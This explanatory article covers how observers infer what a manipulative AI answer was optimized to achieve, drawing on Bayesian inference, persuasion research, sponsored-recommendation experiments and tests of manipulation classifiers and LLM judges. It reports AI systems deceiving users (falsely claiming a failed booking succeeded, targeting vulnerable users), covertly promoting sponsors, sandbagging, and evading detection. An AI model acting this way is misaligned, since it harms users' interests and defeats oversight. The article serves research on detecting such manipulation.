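# Inferring What a Manipulative AI Output Was Optimized to Achieve

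## What it means for an output to have a target

A language model's answer can move its reader toward a belief or an action that the answer never mentions. A shopping assistant may favour a product because a sponsor pays for the recommendation. A chatbot may agree with a user because agreement earned high ratings during training. Inferring an output's target means working backwards from the text, and from whatever else an observer knows, to the belief or action that the text serves to produce. This problem overlaps with the study of AI manipulation, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from that user. Cognitive scientists have long modelled the more general problem of how people infer a stranger's goal from the stranger's actions.

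Suppose a user tells an AI assistant that they like investment fund A and asks whether to keep their money in it. The assistant says yes, spends a full paragraph on fund A's fees, returns and risk, and dismisses the rival fund B in one sentence.

Four explanations fit this text. It may be an honest judgement that A is the better fund and B needed little discussion. The company that runs the assistant may have a deal with A's managers and want the answer to sell A. Training may have taught the model that users reward agreement, and this user had already announced a favourite. Or the model may be able to analyse B well but be hiding this because someone is testing how good it is at finance. Researchers call this sandbagging, which means concealing an ability by performing worse than one can.

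### Target, tactic, effect and principal

The *target* of an output is the belief or action that some process shaped the output to produce in the reader. If the fund answer is a sales pitch, the target is that the user leaves the money in A. If it is a bid for approval, the target is that the user is pleased, and where the money ends up hardly matters. If it is sandbagging, the relevant reader is whoever is testing the model, and the target is their belief that the model is poor at comparing funds. An honest answer also has a target, which is that the user has an accurate view of the two funds, but that target is not hidden.

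A *tactic* is the means by which an output influences its reader, such as flattery, fear or selective facts. In the example, the tactic is the lopsided attention to A. The *effect* is what the output actually changes in the reader, which can be completely different from the target. The user may read the answer and sell anyway.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured tactics and effects separately, in experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people. In one task, which resembled the fund example, participants split a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. For some of them, the model Gemini 3 Pro argued for one of the two under a covert goal in its instructions. One version of the instructions also told the model to use manipulative cues such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In a parallel task on public policy,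 the team found these cues in 30.3% of responses when the instructions asked for them and in 8.8% when the instructions gave only the goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how many people changed their minds or acted in that task. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap in 1,035 conversations about everyday advice. Whether an automated detector spotted any manipulative strategy had almost no correlation with how far the person's belief moved, so detecting a tactic reveals little about its effect. The effect is also a poor guide to the target, since it may be accidental. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, bans AI systems that deploy manipulative techniques "with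 the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour, so a regulator with good evidence of the effect might never need to identify the target.

The *principal* is the person or organisation whose interests the target serves. A sponsor is the obvious candidate, but a developer can also be the principal. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own makers more than controversies about other companies. Sandbagging might have no human principal. Lawyers face the same difficulty when they ask whose intention a machine's behaviour reflects. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking to the designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effect of the system, which may point to different people.

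### Three meanings of "optimized for"

In one sense, an output's target comes from the model's training. Developers usually start from a *base model*, a language model that has learned only to predict text, and then train it to act as an assistant. Much of this later training uses a *reward function*, which scores the model's behaviour, and adjusts the model to raise that score. This changes the model's *policy*, the (usually probabilistic) rule by which it picks a response in a given context. If the score came from users' thumbs-up ratings, the fund answer is optimized for approval in this sense, regardless of what happens inside the model when it writes.

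An output can also serve an instruction. A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that a model receives before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) prints one from a book-shopping experiment. It tells the model to steer people to sponsored books and adds, "Users should not be able to detect your persuasive intent in any way." Softer wording can be enough. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) only suggested that a flight-booking assistant favour certain airlines. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost nearly twice as much as the alternative.

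In the remaining sense, a target is an aim that the model itself represents. People often talk about a model's motivations without claiming that it represents an aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI behaviour, treats a motivation as a pattern that favours actions it "believes" will lead to some outcome, and offers this purely as a way to predict what a model will do. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism. They gave a coding model lists of small tasks and found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) whose output encodes the next task. When they took that output from three tokens before the model began to write the code and fed it back into the same model, it produced a correct plain-language description of the task more than 90%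 of the time. When they transplanted the output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the same task there. This is good evidence that a model can represent what it is about to do, but a task such as "check whether a word is a palindrome" is very different from "make this user keep fund A", which is an aim about somebody else's mind.

An experiment can test whether a model is following an instruction or pursuing an aim. If a model that recommends sponsored flights were pursuing the company's revenue, a higher commission should make it recommend them more strongly. Wu and colleagues varied the commission between 1%, 10% and 20% and the user's wealth between $400 and $200,000, then fitted a statistical model with separate weights for the user's interest and the company's. Most of the language models responded to the user's interest. They responded less consistently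 to the commission, though some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that the rate could hardly rise. To the extent that the result holds up, it looks more like compliance with a suggestion than an attempt to make the company money.

### Effects that nobody intended

Training can shape an output toward an effect that no person wanted. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) describes manipulation along four axes (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), and the first two matter most here.

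An *incentive* for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the system's reward in training. Causal influence diagrams make this precise by connecting a system's decisions to the things they affect and to its reward in a graph. There is an incentive to influence a user's mood if some path from decision to reward runs through the mood. *Intent* is a stronger condition, which requires that we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour bears on an objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is attempting to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. One proposal for assessing *harm* is to ask whether the person would have been better off without the action, but choosing the baseline for that comparison is partly a value judgement.

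A system's incentives and its intent can differ. A system may never act on an incentive, because it had too little data or because training led to different behavior. A system trying random actions can also manipulate by accident. In the fund example, a model rewarded for approval has an incentive to agree, and it may agree without representing the user's approval anywhere. This only requires that agreeable answers scored well and that training made them more frequent.

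*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a model learned to manipulate users without being instructed to. The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to react badly when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or sometimes to try to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In a therapy-like setting where only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and behaved normally with the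 rest. Because the users were simulated and the researchers made the feedback easy to game, the experiments do not show how often deployed chatbots do this.

On its own, the question about the weather reads as friendly advice. Only someone who knows about the failed tool call can see that its target is a user who gives up on the booking.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) sorts "hidden intentions" into ten categories. The term covers agendas that a developer may plant and agendas that may emerge from training. A target in the sense used here can likewise exist without anyone having chosen it.

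### The inference as Bayes' rule

In its general form the inference is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(target | output, context) ∝ P(output | target, context) × P(target | context)

The *context* is everything surrounding the output that an observer may know, including the question, the user, the setting, and other outputs. The last factor, the prior, is how plausible a target is in that context before the observer reads the answer. The middle factor, the likelihood, is how probable this answer would be from an assistant that had the target, so it is the policy of a hypothetical assistant. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the candidate targets' probabilities sum to one gives the posterior on the left, which is how plausible each target is after the observer has read the answer.

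Cognitive scientists use the same scheme and call it Bayesian inverse planning, which *AutoToM* (2025) traces to work by Baker and colleagues in 2009. Researchers assume that an agent acts rationally on its goals and beliefs, then infer those goals and beliefs from its actions.

Invented figures illustrate how the rule applies to the fund answer. In the last two columns, the observer has raised the prior for a sale to 50% after also learning that the assistant's operator has a deal with A's managers.

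| Explanation | Prior | Chance of such an answer | Posterior | Prior, deal known | Posterior, deal known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest judgement | 80% | 10% | 50% | 42% | 15% |
| Sponsor's sale | 5% | 40% | 13% | 50% | 73% |
| User's approval | 14% | 40% | 35% | 7% | 11% |
| Sandbagging | 1% | 30% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

A fact about the operator changes the verdict from "probably honest" to "probably a sale", even though the text stays the same. The answer is equally likely whether it was aimed at a sale or at approval, so only the prior probabilities of those aims can distinguish them, however closely we read the text.

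Both factors are hard to obtain. The likelihood requires a believable account of how a sponsor's assistant or a flatterer would write. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), which infers people's goals from their actions, takes such probabilities from a language model. The list of candidate targets may also be incomplete, since methods of this kind typically consider only a finite set of goals or simple symbolic ones, as *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes. If the true target is missing, the rule still divides all the probability among the wrong ones.

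The prior has to come from facts about the world, which change quickly. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), and extended them to 31 European markets in August, according to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026). This somewhat raises the prior that an output was optimized for a sale. But *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found in May that the documented advertisements in AI assistants were clearly labelled units, and identified no production system that publicly discloses an open auction for sponsored content inside the answer. The prior would be quite different for a fund manager's own chatbot.

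Published tests of detectors often leave out the prior. A common measure is the *AUC*, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUC is the same whether one answer in two is a covert sale or one in ten thousand, but the posterior probability that a flagged answer is a covert sale is much lower in the second case.

### What the observer has to work with

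An observer with only one output relies heavily on the prior, as in the table. Many outputs can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose a second user says that they like fund B, and the same assistant tells them to keep it. Suppose also that the probability of this answer is 3% from an honest assistant that thinks A is better, 2% from one serving A's sponsor, 40% from a flatterer and 30% from a sandbagger. Starting from the table's first posterior, and treating the two answers as independent once the target is fixed, the probability that the assistant is seeking approval rises from 35% to about 86%. Wu and colleagues also used many outputs. They ran 100 trials per condition and drew the sponsored airlines at random each time, which kept a model's preference for a brand from being mistaken for loyalty to a sponsor. Large samples can still mislead when results are averaged over all users. In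 the experiment by Williams and colleagues, such an average would have hidden most of what happened to the vulnerable 2%.

An observer who can ask new questions can choose ones that the assistant would answer differently depending on its target, but the questions may change the behaviour under study. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four prompts that a user could type to avoid a sponsored recommendation. The most effective prompt cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47, averaged over ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. This helps the user, but an investigator who started with such a prompt would see an assistant that seemed unbiased.

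An observer can learn which incentives existed from the training data and the reward together. Carroll and colleagues stress that the objective alone is not enough, since a model can also pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet. Even with both, the observer cannot determine the model's own aim. Researchers have proved that different reward functions can fit the same behaviour exactly, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

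The remaining source of evidence is the model's internals. Carroll and colleagues observe that some criteria in formal definitions of intent are hard to establish without access to a system's utility function and its model of the world, neither of which is readily accessible in a language model. Sen Sharma and colleagues tried their readout on a model fine-tuned with other researchers' recipe to give risky financial advice. A user wrote that they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do. Before the first word of the reply, the readout already referred to actions that could lead to a significant change, such as ending the relationship, while the original model's readout was more benign. The researchers present this as a qualitative example and note that readouts do not always match what the model goes on to write. Even a faithful readout would show only what the model is about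 to recommend, not what the recommendation is meant to achieve.

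## How people and models read a persuader's goal from what is said

Most readers of an AI answer can see its words and have some idea of the setting, but they can't see the model's internals. People rely on the same kind of evidence whenever a stranger tries to persuade them. *Intentions and Information in Discourse* (Asher and Lascarides, 1994) presents a set of logical rules by which a reader could infer a writer's goal from such evidence.

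### From an utterance to a goal

One of their examples is "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." Suppose the reader knows that the bill would be bad for big business but not what the writer wants. The main rule for inferring this is the *practical syllogism*, a form of reasoning about action that goes back to Aristotle. If a person A wants φ, thinks φ is not yet the case, and thinks that doing ψ would eventually bring φ about, then normally A intends to do ψ. Here ψ is writing the two sentences and φ is some change in the reader's mind. The word "normally" makes this a default rule, which further facts can override.

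The rule runs from wants to actions, and the reader has to run it backwards:

1. The reader connects the sentences. A president who supports big business would veto a bill that hurts it, so the first sentence gives a reason for the second.
2. Anyone who accepts the first sentence and the connection will normally come to believe the second. The reader now expects a veto.
3. The reader assumes that the writer saw this coming. Asher and Lascarides call this assumption *Charity* and write it as B_I φ > B_A B_I φ. If the interpreter I believes φ, then normally the author A believes that I believes it.
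4. The reader assumes that the writer wrote the sentences on purpose.
5. The reader now has the conclusion of the practical syllogism (the writer meant to write this) and one of its premises (the writer expected it to produce belief in a veto). The missing premise would explain both, so the reader infers it: the writer wanted them to believe that Bush will veto the bill.

The last step is abduction, or inference to an explanation, and more than one goal may explain the same sentences. Asher and Lascarides call this the problem of choice. They mention a weighting scheme by other researchers that could handle it, but they don't include one in their rules. In the Bayesian terms of the previous section, their logic has no prior. Later models of polite speech do assign weights to a speaker's competing goals.

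The same two sentences support different conclusions depending on what the reader already knows. If the reader has just said that Bush won't veto any more bills, they know the writer is trying to prove that he will veto this one, and they infer that the bill must be bad for business. If the reader instead knows the writer is arguing that Bush is a friend of business, they take the veto as evidence for that claim.

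A reader can also infer a goal that nobody mentions. In another of the paper's examples, someone proposes going home by five to get to the hardware store before it closes and finish the bookshelves that night. A natural reply is that they don't need to go to the store because the listener has borrowed a saw from Jane. Nobody had mentioned a saw, and the listener could infer that buying one was part of the plan only because they knew what the bookshelves still needed.

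In the previous section's example, the user reads the answer about fund A and comes to think that A is the better fund. They assume that the assistant foresaw this and answered on purpose, so they conclude that it wanted them to think A is better. This is correct, or close to it, whether the assistant is honest or working for A's managers. But a sponsored assistant would also have foreseen a sale, and a flattering one would have foreseen a pleased user, and the rules give no reason to prefer one foreseen consequence to another. With these rules, the user can infer only that the assistant wanted them to hold the belief that its words openly support. To identify the goal of a manipulative output, they must also work out why anyone would want them to hold that belief.

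Applying this to a language model raises two further problems. Charity assumes an author who anticipates the reader's reaction, and a model that training has pushed toward agreeable answers may not do so. The inference also requires the text to form a coherent argument. Asher and Lascarides point out that if the first sentence called Bush weak-willed, the reader would find no link to the veto and could not work out what the writer intended. Flattery and fear often influence people without supplying a reason, so this method helps little in the cases that look most manipulative.

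### When people suspect an ulterior motive

People partly fill this gap with what they know about persuaders. In *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, Friestad and Wright (1994) argued that theories of persuasion had ignored what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. In their model, a shopper who hears a compliment from a sales clerk can ask what the clerk stands to gain and adjust their opinion of both the product and the clerk.

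Shoppers do not always consider whether a salesperson has an ulterior motive. *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) reports several experiments that varied how easily such a motive came to mind and how much spare attention a person had. When the motive was obvious, both people who were busy dealing with the salesperson and people who only watched took it into account. When it was less obvious, the busy people were less likely to think of it and rated the salesperson as more sincere than the onlookers did.

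According to Chen Xing's *Notes on Campbell & Kirmani (2000)*, the experimenters made the salesperson's motive more or less obvious by having the salesperson flatter the customer either before the purchase, when a compliment might help close the sale, or afterwards, when it can't. The notes also report that reminding busy people of persuasion motives, in a context unrelated to the sale, made them more suspicious, but reminding people of persuasion *tactics* did not. That fits the fund example, where learning of the operator's deal changed the verdict.

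A chatbot user is in roughly the same position as the busy customer. They are occupied with solving a problem and composing the next message, and nothing on the screen looks like a salesperson. Someone who reads the transcript later, with time to spare and a reason to wonder who paid for the assistant, should be better at inferring its goal. This is an extrapolation, because Campbell and Kirmani studied human salespeople, but the two conditions they identified apply easily to chatbots.

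Greater suspicion does not necessarily make people more accurate, however. Main (2004), in *Consumer responses to flattery during sales transactions*, found that people imagining a shopping scenario reacted more negatively to flattery after a purchase than the situation warranted. Timing mattered even less in a field experiment, where real shoppers responded to whether the clerk had flattered them and largely ignored whether the flattery could still serve a sale. Main calls this the sinister attribution error. It is a false alarm about the persuader's goal, because the shopper recognises the tactic and assumes its usual motive even when that motive no longer makes sense.

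Readers also differ in how much of a hint they need. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* compares "prevention-focused" people, who attend mainly to avoiding losses, with "promotion-focused" people, who attend mainly to gains. Their opinions of a brand differed only when a message hinted at manipulative intent without making it very plain. A competent covert advertiser would presumably aim for this middle range. Priming promotion-focused people to be suspicious made them react like prevention-focused people.

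People who correctly identify a persuader's goal may still be influenced. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* summarises research in which people discounted compliments that had an obvious ulterior motive, but kept their initial favourable reaction alongside the discounted one. *Beyond Skepticism* reports four studies in which thinking about persuasion made a persuader *more* credible. So we can't tell whether someone has identified the persuader's goal from whether they resisted it.

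### Persuaders who announce what they want

The benchmark *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on a version of the same task, using 525 written dialogues in which one speaker tries to persuade another. The dialogues cover 35 everyday domains, and the models answer questions about each speaker's desires, beliefs and intentions as the conversation goes on.

On the face of it, a capable model can identify a persuader's goal almost perfectly. GPT-4o answered 98.75% of the questions about the persuader's desire correctly, compared with 100% for human participants and 50% for guessing. Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model, scored 98.2%, but Llama-3.1-8B scored only 58.8%.

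The wording of the question greatly weakens this evidence. Its template is whether the persuader is likely to do something, with the goal of the persuasion filled in, so a model only has to recognise the goal. The dialogues make this easier still. In the printed example, Bob opens by inviting Alice on a botanical garden tour and spends the following turns praising the garden. The source dialogues all end with the listener agreeing to the persuader's proposal or considering it, so the persuader will usually have stated it. Models made more of their errors on this question early in a conversation, before the persuader had repeated the pitch. Neither the question nor the dialogues resemble a case where an assistant has been instructed to hide its purpose from the user.

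The persuader's "intention" was much harder to identify. The models chose among six options based on well-known principles of persuasion, such as making something seem scarce, showing expertise, or praising the listener. These are closer to what the previous section called tactics. GPT-4o scored 46% and human participants 78%, while guessing would give about 17%. Asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference. The labels may explain part of the shortfall, since another language model produced them for most of the dialogues after three graduate students had annotated 25. One remark can also serve two tactics at once, and even the human participants missed more than a fifth of the questions.

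The models' errors are more informative than the score. Most models leaned toward the same wrong answer, that the persuader wanted to make the other person feel accepted through concessions, promises or benefits. Yu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training models to be safe and polite caused this bias. If they're right, a model asked to examine a sales pitch may tend to read it as kindness. The models in the study date from 2024 and earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher, but a higher score on a question that contains its own answer would still be weak evidence that a model can find a hidden target.

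Yu and colleagues also asked whether the *listener* was being persuaded. GPT-4o answered 50% of these questions correctly, compared with 85% for human participants and 33% for guessing. It often could not tell whether the persuasion was working, though it could nearly always confirm what the persuader wanted.

### Predicting how far a belief moves

In fiction, the writer decides whether a listener is persuaded. For their PUPPET dataset, Shen and colleagues instead measured the beliefs of real people. They gave GPT-4o one of five kinds of hidden incentive: making the user dependent on the assistant, putting productivity above well-being, extracting personal data, selling something, or shaping the user's view of a topic. Each kind had a harmful and a prosocial version. Other participants talked to an assistant with no hidden incentive.

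The 1,035 participants lived in the US or the UK and had a mean age of 42. Each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For investing, the statement was that putting more money into investments, even high-risk ones, is generally beneficial. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with the assistant and rated the statement again.

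Across all conditions, ratings rose by 3.3 points on average. The median change was close to zero and the standard deviation was about 22 points, so some people's ratings changed a lot despite the small average.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and real changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no correlation. GPT-4o did best, with a root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that penalises large misses) of 20 points. Predicting the average change for everybody would give an error of about 22 points, so GPT-4o was a small improvement. Adding the person's age, personality scores and values made little difference for most models.

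Existing manipulation detectors did far worse than the predictors. A prompt from earlier work on film dialogue gave a correlation of −0.02 with the size of the belief change, and one from work on courtroom transcripts gave 0.04. The best result was 0.137, from a rating of overall persuasiveness on a scale of 1 to 5. The comparison is a little unfair to the detectors, because they did not have the person's starting belief. Someone who begins at 95 out of 100 has almost no room to move up, so a predictor that has this information can rule out a large increase whatever the assistant wrote.

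The correlation of 0.46 measures how well the predictor estimates the assistant's effect on a belief, not how well it identifies what the assistant was after. Shen and colleagues wrote each statement to match the hidden incentive, and the predictor receives that statement along with the transcript. The statement identifies the belief at stake, so the predictor only has to estimate how far that belief moved. The prediction should be zero for an assistant that pushes risky investments as hard as it can and convinces nobody, but it might be large for an honest assistant that tells a nervous saver something new and true.

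A test of target recovery could use the same conversations. It would withhold the statement, ask which of the five incentives the assistant had, if any, and score the answer against the instruction the researchers gave. The participants' questionnaire came somewhat closer to this. It asked how manipulative the assistant seemed and whether it was pushing them toward a decision that would harm or benefit them, but it didn't ask what the assistant was pushing them toward.

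### A known sponsor behind the recommendation

Sponsored recommendations offer a cleaner case because the researchers choose the commercial target. The team that tried four user prompts against sponsored flight advice, mentioned in the previous section, also reran Wu and colleagues' flight experiment on twelve models. Ten open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and two OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o, in 53.0%. Individual models ranged from 17% to 81%. These figures depend on which language model classified the replies. With a different classifier, the open models' average was 71%.

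A traveller's wealth affects how much they can infer from one such recommendation. The model gpt-3.5-turbo recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. A sensible human travel agent would also suggest more expensive flights to richer clients, so a sponsored recommendation to a wealthy user looks like ordinary attention to the client's budget.

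In another experiment, the user was in financial distress and the sponsor was a payday lender. Both OpenAI models promoted the lender in all of their 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Even one such answer is strong evidence that something other than the user's interest shaped it, because an honest and competent adviser would almost never give it. The same is true when a user asks to book a particular airline and the model brings up another. In the replication, gpt-4o brought up the sponsored airline in 79 of 100 trials of this kind, and it disclosed the sponsorship in only 29% of those 79.

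An answer's overall quality is unlikely to reveal its sponsor. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing models to include ads in their replies lowered their performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks. A user can't notice a drop that small from a few conversations.

The user can, however, ask again with an extra request. These are the replication's rates of sponsored recommendations with each of its four requests:

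| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

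The comparison table looks like the best of the four at detecting lies. In 1,000 paired trials, the open models made a sponsored recommendation only without the table in 465 pairs and only with it in 6. If an assistant recommends an expensive airline, then switches to a cheap one when the traveller asks for a table, it would be natural to conclude that the first answer served a sponsor.

But the request also tells the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and the sponsored flight costs about twice as much as the alternative. An honest assistant that had preferred the expensive flight for its shorter journey would switch too, because the user has now told it to decide on price. The switch is therefore almost equally likely with or without a sponsor, so by Bayes' rule it barely changes the odds that there was one. It does show that the first answer was not decided by price. The table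 itself may also have little effect, since the plain instruction to choose the cheapest flight lowered the open models' rate to 2.4% without a table.

Asking the assistant to disregard any sponsorship instruction is a better test for a sponsor, although it protects users of the open models slightly less well. The request adds no new criterion for choosing a flight, so an assistant with no such instruction should mostly repeat its recommendation. When asked, sponsored open models drop the sponsored flight about 96% of the time on average. If an unsponsored assistant changed its recommendation 10% of the time (an invented figure), a switch would be nearly ten times as likely with a sponsor as without. Seeing a switch would then raise the probability of a sponsor from, say, 20% to about 70%.

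That calculation depends heavily on the 10% figure. An honest assistant might take the request as an accusation and switch to the cheapest option to look impartial, which would shrink the ratio. To measure how often this happens, someone would have to send the same request to assistants known to have no sponsor. A failure to switch is also weak evidence of honesty, because some models put the operator's instructions above the user's. The open model gpt-oss-120b still recommended the sponsored flight in 13% of trials after the user had told it not to favour sponsors.

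## Asking a classifier or a language model to name the aim

An auditor may have millions of answers to examine and will want software to read them. One option is a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into classes. Another is to ask a language model to judge each answer. Srivastav and colleagues tested both on answers they had deliberately made manipulative.

### Ten categories and their goals

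The team drew its ten categories of hidden intention from research on human persuasion, and assigned each one a "manipulation goal".

| Category | What the output does | Assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic vagueness | Hedges and avoids a clear answer | Steer interpretation without saying anything that could prove false |
| Authority bias | Claims unearned expertise, invents citations | Make the user comply and check less |
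| Safetyism | Refuses or moralises about harmless questions | Protect an institution by keeping users off sensitive topics |
| Simulated consensus | Invents agreement ("most people think") | Persuade through social pressure |
| Unsafe coding | Supplies insecure code | Put speed and convenience above security |
| Commercial manipulation | Promotes a brand without disclosure | Shape purchases while appearing neutral |
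| Political manipulation | Favours one ideology while appearing neutral | Influence political attitudes |
| Selective personalisation | Mirrors and flatters the user's views | Keep the user engaged |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses fear, guilt or false closeness | Bypass rational scrutiny |
| Disinformation and bias | States false or slanted claims confidently | Shape beliefs and decisions |

Few of these goals are targets in the sense used here. Commercial manipulation comes closest, because its goal is a purchase. Authority bias, simulated consensus and emotional manipulation are tactics, and a company could use any of them to sell a fund or win a vote. If a detector correctly identifies emotional manipulation, the investigator still has to find out what the manipulation was meant to achieve.

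An output can also match a category without having been optimized for that category's goal. To show that all ten categories occur outside the laboratory, Srivastav and colleagues wrote five prompts likely to elicit each one and tested each set on three publicly available models. Every model produced at least one match. One prompt came from a user who wanted a cheap, sturdy car and asked a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to choose between Chevrolet and Dongfeng. The reply referred to "Cheapskate Chevrolet" and favoured Dongfeng, which the team counts as commercial manipulation. But the same reply treats Chevrolet as a luxury brand, so it seems more likely to be a very small model's mistake than an attempt to promote Dongfeng.

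### Trained classifiers and new topics

The team used two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-3B, without retraining them, to produce answers with known labels. A workflow sorted questions by topic and made the model manipulate only when a question met a set condition. For example, the model promoted Mercedes to people asking about cars and dodged questions about pizza. Each category of manipulation also had a version with a different topic, such as promoting Lenovo to people asking about laptops or dodging questions about plants. ChatGPT wrote 400 questions per category, half of which triggered the manipulation.

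The label records whether the workflow induced the behaviour, so it does not depend on anyone's reading of the text. As a check, three annotators read 40 answers per category without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the label for at least 87.5% of the answers in every category, and for all 40 in three categories.

To build the classifiers, the team converted each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content, and trained one classifier per category. The classifiers worked very well on new answers about the training topic but failed when the same manipulation appeared under another topic, such as when a classifier trained on evasive answers about pizza had to recognise evasive answers about plants. In several categories the F1 score fell below 0.15. F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged answers that really are manipulative,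 with *recall*, the share of manipulative answers that get flagged, and a perfect score is 1. Every answer in this test was manipulative, so if the score comes from this test alone, a value below 0.15 means the classifier caught fewer than one in twelve.

The classifiers also flagged harmless answers that resembled the training topic. They could flag a factual reply to a question about what right-wing extremists think about immigration, because such a reply shares so much vocabulary with propaganda. They still detected a few categories moderately well on the new topic, but mainly because the manipulative answers shared stock phrases.

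### Three ways to ask a judge

Srivastav and colleagues expected a language model to do better as a judge because it can take the question and the context into account. Each judge saw the user's prompt and the response and had to answer yes or no. In one condition, its instructions described the category at issue. In another, they defined all ten categories and asked whether any was present, and in the third, they gave only general hints about manipulation. The table shows the share of manipulative answers each judge missed, then the share of clean answers it wrongly flagged. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and o3 are OpenAI models, and Claude Opus 4 is Anthropic's.

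| Judge | Told the category | Given all ten | Given none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | not tested | 2% / 66% |

When given no category to look for, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative answers, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of them but also flagged two thirds of the clean ones. Some of this contrast may reflect how readily each model flags an answer, rather than how well it distinguishes manipulative answers from clean ones. A yes-or-no verdict gives no way to adjust the threshold for flagging afterwards. It may also leave evidence unused, since comparing a text's probability under each suspected aim can reveal things that prompted classifiers miss.

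Results differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. Without a category, GPT-4.1 missed 96% of the strategically vague answers and o3 missed all of them. When told to look for vagueness, GPT-4.1 missed 23% and o3 missed 51%. Naming the category made the judges miss more commercial manipulation. GPT-5.4 missed 14% of these answers without the category and 51% with it. One possible reason is that the instructions list promoting a single product as a warning sign. But a printed example of a manipulative answer praises the Mercedes E-Class and also mentions cars from four other brands, so it looks fairly balanced.

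Even when told the category, a judge often had to assess the text rather than infer an aim. For safetyism, it had to decide whether the response answered the user's question. For unsafe coding, it had to decide whether the program was vulnerable. GPT-4.1 flagged 34% of the programs labelled clean, and GPT-5.4 flagged 55%. These count as false alarms, but the programs came from small models that could easily write insecure code without being told to. Some of the flagged programs may well have been vulnerable. The judge would then have been right about the code, even though the program was correctly labelled clean because the workflow had not asked for the flaw.

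None of the three conditions tested whether a judge could name the aim. When the judge was given the category, the auditor had already supplied the hypothesis, much as the questions in the PersuasiveToM benchmark supplied the persuader's goal. Without the category, a yes counted as correct even if it was based on the wrong kind of manipulation. The judges had to justify their verdicts, and those justifications could be scored against the workflow's instructions, but Srivastav and colleagues did not do this. They did read the reasoning of one judge, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it frequently explained manipulative answers away as harmless.

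### When manipulation is rare

Half of the answers in these tests were manipulative. In ordinary use the proportion is probably far lower, which changes what a flag means. If π is the proportion of manipulative outputs, Bayes' rule gives

precision = (caught × π) / (caught × π + false alarms × (1 − π))

where "caught" and "false alarms" are the judge's rates on manipulative and clean outputs.

If 1% of 10,000 outputs were manipulative, GPT-4.1 would catch 88 of those 100 when told the right category. It would also wrongly flag 10% of the 9,900 clean outputs, or 990, so only 88 of its 1,078 flags, about 8%, would be right. With no category given, it would catch 80 and wrongly flag 19% of the clean outputs, or 1,881, so 80 of its 1,961 flags, about 4%, would be right. By contrast, about 90% of its flags were right on the balanced test set when it was given the category.

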